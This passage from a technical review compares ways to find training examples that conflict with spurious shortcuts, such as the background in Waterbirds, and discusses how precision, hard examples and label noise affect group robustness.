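| 2% | 47.1% → 86.1% | 1,000 → 388 | 52% → 37% |
| 5% | 76.3% → 96.6% | 1,000 → 430 | 34% → 18% |

The intersection removes images that a single run flagged by chance. It would probably keep mislabeled images, which should score highly from every starting point.

### Fine-tuning on the flagged set

Jung and colleagues then take a trained model and fine-tune it for 100 steps with the loss

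average loss on the flagged set + 0.1 · average loss on a random sample of the other examples

The method updates all the layers because refitting only the last one was not enough on strongly biased data. The flagged set carries ten elevenths of the total weight. On Waterbirds, this set contains at most 200 images, so each flagged image counts at least 230 times as much as an unflagged one. That is more than twice the factor in Just Train Twice.

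The table shows the precision of the final flagged sets and the accuracy of a standard model before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy is measured on the worst group for Waterbirds, on the minority for BFFHQ, and on test data without the shortcut correlation for the other datasets. NICO consists of animal photographs in which some contexts, such as grass or water, are much more common than others.

| Dataset (conflicting share) | Precision | Accuracy before → after |
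|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (1%) | 84.6% | 86.5% → 89.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (1%) | 68.2% | 24.9% → 33.5% |
| BFFHQ (0.5%) | 66.3% | 53.5% → 56.0% |
| Waterbirds (5%) | 64.3% | 68.7% → 87.6% |
| NICO | 94.0% | 39.6% → 43.5% |

The method used no group labels. It used the same five epochs, 100 examples per class and weight of 0.1 on every dataset, but the network, optimiser and learning rate for fine-tuning varied. Fine-tuning also improved models that other methods had already debiased. It raised the worst-group accuracy of a SelecMix model on Waterbirds from 74.7% to 89.7%. It raised that of a Just Train Twice model on CivilComments from 63.7% to 78.5%, but average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 86.9%. Balanced classes may explain much of the CivilComments gain, since LaBonte and colleagues reached 80.5% there with random comments in balanced classes.

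Two further tests suggest that early stopping matters more than the rest of the recipe, at least on Waterbirds. Using ordinary cross-entropy in the identification model lowered the SelecMix result from 89.7% to 88.7%, while using TracIn, an influence estimate that leaves out H, raised it to 90.4%. On BFFHQ, however, the loss function mattered, since ordinary cross-entropy gave no improvement over SelecMix alone.

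### Blurring images after convergence

Kumar wanted to avoid choosing a stopping epoch, which usually takes validation group labels. The identification model trains to convergence. Each training image x then goes through it twice, once as it is and once after a fixed Gaussian blur T, and the method flags the image if the predicted class changes:

flag x if f(T(x)) ≠ f(x)

The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width, enough to destroy fine detail but keep coarse shapes and colours. On Waterbirds it flagged these shares of the training groups:

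| Group | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

Precision for the two minority groups is 36.6% and recall is 70.4%. The error set in Just Train Twice has 45.5% precision and 49% recall for the same groups. The set from early self-influence has 64.3% precision, and its recall can't exceed 54% because it holds at most 200 images.

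According to Kumar, the model classifies majority images by a shared rule but memorises minority images one by one, which makes its predictions on them fragile. A simpler explanation is that blurring hides the bird but leaves the background, so a model that uses both falls back on the background. Its prediction then changes only if the bird and background indicate different classes. The model can't have memorised new test images, so blurring those would help decide between the two explanations.

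The blurring test needs a model that classifies the minority images correctly. Early in training, a model predicts "landbird" for a waterbird in a forest both before and after blurring, so the test shows no change. This fits Kumar's preliminary finding that the signal is weaker at earlier checkpoints.

For the second training, Kumar divides each class into flagged and unflagged images and samples the resulting four sets equally often.

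| Test accuracy | Standard training | Flagged sets | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. These figures come from one dataset and one random seed. Kumar did not vary the strength of the blur, compare the method with published ones under the same conditions, or report systematically how the signal changes during training. Sampling the four sets equally also balances the two classes, and Kumar included no control that balances only the classes. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from carefully tuned standard training.

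### What a false positive costs

Kumar thinks false positives do little harm and therefore prioritizes recall over precision. Jung and colleagues instead argue that the success of these methods depends largely on precision, since upweighting aligned examples by mistake can strengthen the shortcut.

Kumar's own numbers favour precision more than the report suggests. The flagged images of each class always receive a quarter of the draws, so every false positive takes draws away from the minority images. The flag rates give the share of draws in which the background still predicts the label:

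| Flagged set | Precision | Recall | Background predicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | – | – | 95% |
| Kumar's flags | 37% | 70% | 78% |
| Same false positives, all minority images found | 45% | 100% | 74% |
| Same minority images found, no false positives | 100% | 70% | 49% |

Finding the missing minority images would hardly weaken the shortcut, whereas removing the false positives would make the background uninformative.

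The test results are consistent with this. Recall was almost equal for the two minority groups, but 66% of the flagged landbirds were false positives, compared with 49% of the flagged waterbirds. Waterbirds on land gained 82% of what they would have gained from true group labels, while landbirds on water gained only 27%. With one seed, this gap could be chance, but a difference in recall can't explain it.

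In experiments by Jung and colleagues, the benefit of intersecting flagged sets also depended on how common conflicting examples were. They fine-tuned SelecMix models on the flagged set from one run and on the intersection of the sets from three runs. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting examples, the smaller, purer intersection raised accuracy from 40.8% to 46.2%. With 20%, the set from one run already had 97% precision, and using the intersection lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 66.7%. Once a set is nearly pure, losing more than half of its images hurts accuracy more than keeping the last false positives does.

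Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, also argue for identifying groups accurately. They train a classifier to predict the shortcut by looking for a feature that predicts the label in the training data but relates to it differently in a second dataset. Their groups had higher precision and recall than those of earlier methods and led to better worst-group accuracy, so the comparison can't show whether precision or recall mattered. Their groups also sometimes worked better than the official ones when images from different groups were blended during training. Precision measured against official labels is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful a flagged set is.

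### False positives with wrong labels

Kumar did not test how much harm is done by false positives that are mislabelled, which a converged model also memorises. The blurring rule doesn't use the given label directly, but a model that has fitted every training example predicts the given label for each of them. The rule therefore flags exactly the images for which the model's prediction no longer matches the given label after blurring. A landbird in a forest with the label "waterbird" would probably be flagged, because neither the blurred background nor the blurred bird supports that label.

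Experiments on label noise support this. Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise*, measured how often a network's prediction for a CIFAR-100 training image stayed the same when the image was randomly altered. As the network overfitted, this consistency fell much further for mislabeled images than for correctly labeled ones. *INN (2021)* blends each training image with its nearest neighbour in feature space. Predictions on the blends still helped separate wrong labels from right ones late in training, when predictions on the original images no longer did.

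Measures based on very small changes to an image may work less well at convergence. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss gradient changes when pixels change slightly. With 1% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, this curvature identified the mislabeled images with an AUC of 0.974. They averaged it over all epochs because curvature on the training images falls once overfitting sets in. By then the network is so confident that tiny changes barely affect its output, though a strong blur can still push an image into another class.

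The harm from such false positives depends on the weighting. Suppose that 10% of Waterbirds labels are flipped at random, and that blurring flags every mislabeled image and flags the others at Kumar's rates. Mislabeled landbirds on land would then make up about 20% of the draws, and correctly labeled ones about 37%. Most of the landbirds on land that are drawn would still have the correct label, so the reversal that ruined Just Train Twice would be unlikely. But correctly labeled waterbirds on land would fall from 13% of the draws to about 2%, which would remove most of the benefit.

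Early self-influence offers no better protection against label noise. Jung and colleagues make conflicting examples easier to find by making them look more like mislabeled ones, and they did not test the method with added label noise. On BFFHQ, the clearest counterexamples to the shortcut, such as young boys and very old women, scored highest. By the same logic, a typical young woman mislabeled as old would also score highly, and fine-tuning would give her image a very large weight.

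These errors can also do serious harm in other methods. Jo and colleagues tested a method that refits the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.3% to 58.7% when they flipped 10% of the labels. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, studied poisoned examples, which an attacker plants in the training data to control the model's behaviour. Group-robustness methods gave more weight to these examples as well as to minority ones, and in one case raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Removing suspected poison also removed minority examples, and in one case lowered group robustness from 55% to 41%.

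Correcting the data first can help, though it is hard to say how much. *MaskTune* reports 80.8% worst-group accuracy for standard training on Waterbirds after its researchers corrected species labels and removed images with several birds, and compares this with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. The gain is about as large as the one from Kumar's reweighting, but it combines the effects of two corrections and comes from comparing separate training setups.

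Li, Fan and colleagues look for wrong labels using a model that has already memorised them. They compare the pattern of an example's gradient across the network's weights, ignoring its size, with the average pattern for each class. They flag the example if its pattern fits better after they switch its label to the closest other class. On the CIFAR-10 version with 40% wrong labels, this method found 61% to 72% of them with a precision of at least 97%. Running it on the 462 images that Kumar flagged could reveal some of the wrong labels among them. It might also flag correctly labelled waterbirds in forests, because the forest could make their gradients resemble those of landbirds.

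## Scoring the object and the background separately

Even when every label is correct, a difficulty score can be high both for examples that conflict with the shortcut, such as a gull in a forest, and for intrinsically hard ones, such as a cormorant with its head tucked away. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) tries to distinguish them by scoring the background and the bird in each image separately.

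Their main example of a score that mixes the two is EL2N, which Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced to decide which training examples to keep. It measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, where y is a vector with a 1 for the labeled class and 0 for every other class:

EL2N = average over training runs of ‖p(x) − y‖

With two classes, EL2N is √2 times one minus the probability the model gives the example's label, so it increases with the loss. Paul and colleagues measured EL2N after a few epochs of training and averaged it over ten runs. They could discard the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing test accuracy. The highest-scoring images included some with unusual backgrounds, some taken from odd angles and some with questionable labels.

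Fazla and Hashemi trained models on Waterbirds with and without the backgrounds, and show two images whose EL2N scores changed considerably without the background. A common bird can score higher than an unusual one just because of its background. Two images are weak evidence, but EL2N was also consistently higher for the minority groups across the whole training set. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, found that EL2N ranked conflicting examples well above chance on five datasets. Forgetting counts were less consistent, with an average precision (precision averaged over the ranking) of 23.9% on Waterbirds, where chance is 4.7%, but only 35.9% on MetaShift, where chance is 30.4%.

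### When the background decides the early loss

Fazla and Hashemi's theorem describes when this happens. Let β_c be the strength of the core feature, β_s the strength of the shortcut, and α the share of aligned examples. The condition is

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

If it holds, then for a period at the start of training, the loss is below log 2 for every aligned example and above log 2 for every conflicting one.

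Before training, the average margin over random starting points is zero, which corresponds to a loss of log 2. The margins then begin to change at these rates:

aligned examples: ½ · [β_c + β_s · (2α − 1)]

conflicting examples: ½ · [β_c − β_s · (2α − 1)]

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of aligned examples minus the share of conflicting ones. It appears because the two groups push the shortcut's weight in opposite directions. On Waterbirds, where 95% of examples are aligned, the factor is 0.9. If the background is twice as strong as the bird (β_s = 2 and β_c = 1), aligned margins grow at a rate of 1.4 and conflicting margins fall at a rate of 0.4. At 95% aligned, the shortcut needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature to meet the condition. At 60% it must be five times as strong, and at 50% it cannot meet the condition at any strength.

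Cumulative loss, EL2N and the area under the margin all depend on the loss at each step, so the same split appears in them. With two classes, a loss of log 2 corresponds to an EL2N of 0.71. The theorem covers only an unspecified early period of training, in a very wide network that processes bird and background with separate parameters. Fazla and Hashemi argue, but don't prove, that the effect persists in scores collected over all of training.

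They also describe the split as independent of how strong the core features are. This goes further than the theorem, which gives every example the same core strength. When an appendix lets the strengths vary, the loss on an unusually clear waterbird in a forest may not rise. With the numbers above, this requires a core feature more than 1.8 times as strong as the average. Difficulty still affects the ranking within a group. For example, a hidden cormorant on water has a higher loss than an obvious gull on the same water.

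### Two models and two losses

To separate the scores, Fazla and Hashemi train two models:

1. Train the first model for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, give every example the weight exp(−loss / median loss), so that well-fitted examples count most.
2. Freeze the first model, and train a second one for the full number of epochs. During this training, add the logarithm of the first model's probability for each class to the second model's score for that class.

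The first stage strengthens the shortcut by giving high-loss examples less weight, as generalized cross-entropy does in Learning from Failure. An example whose loss equals the median gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times the median loss gets 0.007.

The second stage makes the background less useful to the second model. Suppose the first model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.98 for a gull on water. The combined prediction is already right, so the second model learns little from this image. For a gull in a forest, the first model's probability might be 0.02. The second model then has to add log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9, to the log-odds of "waterbird" just to bring the combined prediction to 50%, and the background can't help it.

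Each image's two scores are its average losses under the two models:

background score = average loss of the first model over its epochs

bird score = average loss of the second model, on its own, over its epochs

The averages build on cumulative sample loss, which Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, proposed as a cheap estimate of how far a model memorises an example. If the separation works, images should score as follows:

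| Image | Given label | Background score | Bird score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gull on water | Waterbird | Low | Low |
| Hidden cormorant on water | Waterbird | Low | High |
| Clear gull in a forest | Waterbird | High | Low |
| Hidden cormorant in a forest | Waterbird | High | High |
| Clear sparrow in a forest | Waterbird (wrong) | High | High |

The clear gull in the forest and the hidden cormorant on water now have different scores, but the hidden cormorant in the forest still scores much like the mislabeled sparrow.

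Fazla and Hashemi compared the scores with the losses of models trained on only the birds or only the backgrounds. For the 100 images with the highest bird scores, the bird scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918 with the bird-only model's losses. The background scores had a similarity of 0.823 with the background-only losses and 0.568 with the bird-only losses. The 0.568 is hard to interpret because losses are never negative, so even unrelated sets of losses can have a high cosine similarity. A correlation would have been more informative.

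### Choosing a tenth of the data

The scores determine which images go into a small training subset. The method first groups the images into two clusters by their loss curves under the first model. It draws at random from the high-loss cluster until the cluster is empty or the quota is met, then fills any remaining places from the low-loss cluster. For subsets of at least 40% of the data, it fills them with the images that have the lowest bird scores. For smaller subsets, it divides the low-loss cluster into 50 equal bins by bird score and draws equally from each. On Colored MNIST, it takes the images with the lowest scores at every subset size.

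The table gives worst-group accuracy for standard training with balanced classes, first on all the data and then on different 10% subsets. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the setting is indoors or outdoors. In UrbanCars-B, the task is to tell urban from country cars, and the shortcut is the background. The subset in the last column is built using group labels, with conflicting images picked first and random aligned images filling the remaining places.

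| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Highest EL2N | Two scores | Conflicting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 56.6% | 1.8% | 52.7% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 35.2% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 28.5% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

On Waterbirds, the gain over training on all the data is 10.8 points, although average accuracy falls from 98.0% to 92.8%.

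The bird score probably contributes little to three of these four results. Drawing equally from 50 equal bins gives nearly the same mix as drawing at random, so the gain must come mostly from the background score. A 10% subset also happens to suit Waterbirds. If the high-loss cluster were exactly the 240 conflicting images, the other 240 places would go to about 184 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on water. These counts match the numbers of conflicting images in each class, so the background would no longer predict the label. With larger subsets, the conflicting images run out and the background predicts the label again. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with 40% of the data and 83.7% with 80%. The method needs no group labels, but a good subset size depends on how rare the conflicting examples are.

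MetaShift has more conflicting images than fit into a 10% subset, so picking them first leaves no room for aligned ones, which would explain the 70.1%. The two-score method may do better on MetaShift because its cluster also includes some aligned images, though Fazla and Hashemi don't report the cluster's precision or recall.

The bird score (here a digit score) clearly matters on Colored MNIST. Only 257 training images conflict with the shortcut, so about 95% of the subset has to be aligned with it. When Fazla and Hashemi supplied the true groups, choosing the easiest aligned digits gave 88.3%, compared with 71.7% for random ones.

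### A hundred hard examples can teach the shortcut

They avoid hard aligned examples because of an experiment in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025). Mulchandani and Kim drew a vertical line through 100 CIFAR-10 training images of one class, or 2% of the class, and through every test image of another class. The network hardly ever mistook the second class for the first when the 100 were the easiest images in their class, but it misclassified almost all of those test images when the 100 were the hardest.

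The same happened with text. The researchers removed every MultiNLI pair with a negation word, then added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. Accuracy on other pairs ending in "never" was 55.2% when the 100 contradictions were easy and 1.0% when they were hard, compared with 67.4% without the added word.

Gradient size may explain this. Once a network recognises an easy image by its core feature, the loss is near zero, so the gradients are small and barely increase the network's reliance on the line. On a hard image, the loss stays high, so the updates keep increasing its reliance on any feature that reduces the loss, including the line.

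Removing a few such examples can weaken a shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim trained a gender classifier on CelebA photographs in which only men wore glasses. Leaving out the hardest 10% of the men with glasses clearly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but leaving out the easiest 97% didn't.

These examples can be found without group labels only if the shortcut is weak. Men with glasses were spread evenly over the difficulty ranking, so the researchers could remove the hardest images of each class without knowing who wore glasses. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, the shortcut makes aligned examples easy, so removing the hardest examples would mostly remove the minority. For these datasets, the researchers used group labels to remove hard examples from the aligned groups only. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI.

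On MultiNLI, removing easy aligned pairs instead of hard ones didn't help, which suggests that the improvement came from removing the hard ones. The gain on Waterbirds may come more from balance, since the researchers also made the two classes the same size. Idrissi and colleagues got a similar result on Waterbirds just by making the groups the same size.

### Upweight or remove?

These results are evidence against upweighting every hard example. If a man with glasses is hard to classify, giving his photograph more weight should strengthen the link between glasses and "male". Neither study tested this directly, because both removed examples instead of upweighting them. The risk is probably greatest when the shortcut is weak, since an early error set leaves out most aligned examples if the shortcut is strong. The swap test by Liu and colleagues also suggests that the choice of images within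 each group mattered little on Waterbirds.

Dharmasiri and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains only on hard examples. They kept 40% of each dataset, balanced the classes as far as possible, and compared worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Random | Highest EL2N | Lowest EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
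| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

The hardest examples helped on the first two datasets and hurt on the other three. On CelebA, the easiest examples worked far better, perhaps because the hardest include many people whose hair is only arguably blond.

In a further test on Waterbirds and a version of UrbanCars, Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of examples from each group, so only difficulty varied. Small subsets of each group's hardest examples gave lower worst-group accuracy than subsets of random or easy ones. *Mind the Tail* found the same on Waterbirds. It therefore makes sense to give examples more weight because they conflict with the shortcut, but not just because they are hard.

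Whether to remove easy or hard examples can depend on the class. In text about sexism, *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification* finds the shortcuts in easy sexist examples and hard non-sexist ones, and reports better performance after pruning with EL2N and a second score.

### Neither method was tested with wrong labels

Neither Fazla and Hashemi nor Mulchandani and Kim added wrong labels to their data. Paul and colleagues did, though their data had no known shortcut. They trained on 40% of CIFAR-10 and varied the range of EL2N scores from which they took that 40%. The best range left out about the 500 highest-scoring images with the original labels, and more when 10% of the labels were randomised.

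Removing the hardest examples, as Mulchandani and Kim do for weak shortcuts, should therefore also remove many wrong labels, which could explain part of their gain. Wrong labels might also have affected the result of the experiment with the line. If some of the 100 hardest images were mislabeled, the line would be the only feature that supported their labels.

The two-score method looks much more vulnerable to label noise. Suppose 10% of Waterbirds labels are flipped at random and the first model follows the background perfectly. The high-loss cluster is then the same as the idealised error set of Just Train Twice, in which about two-thirds of the labels are wrong. The cluster has roughly 670 images and a 10% subset holds only 480, so the whole subset comes from this cluster and every label in it contradicts the background. A model trained on this subset would probably learn the shortcut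 in reverse, as Just Train Twice did.

The bird score might prevent this. Ravikumar and colleagues used cumulative loss to find mislabeled examples, and a sparrow labeled "waterbird" should have a high bird score. Fazla and Hashemi draw at random from the high-loss cluster, but they could draw only from its images with low bird scores. That would keep the clearly visible gulls in forests but drop both the mislabeled sparrows and the hidden cormorants in forests. It also assumes that the second model doesn't learn the wrong labels. It might learn them, because its training gives the most weight to images whose labels get a low probability from the first model.
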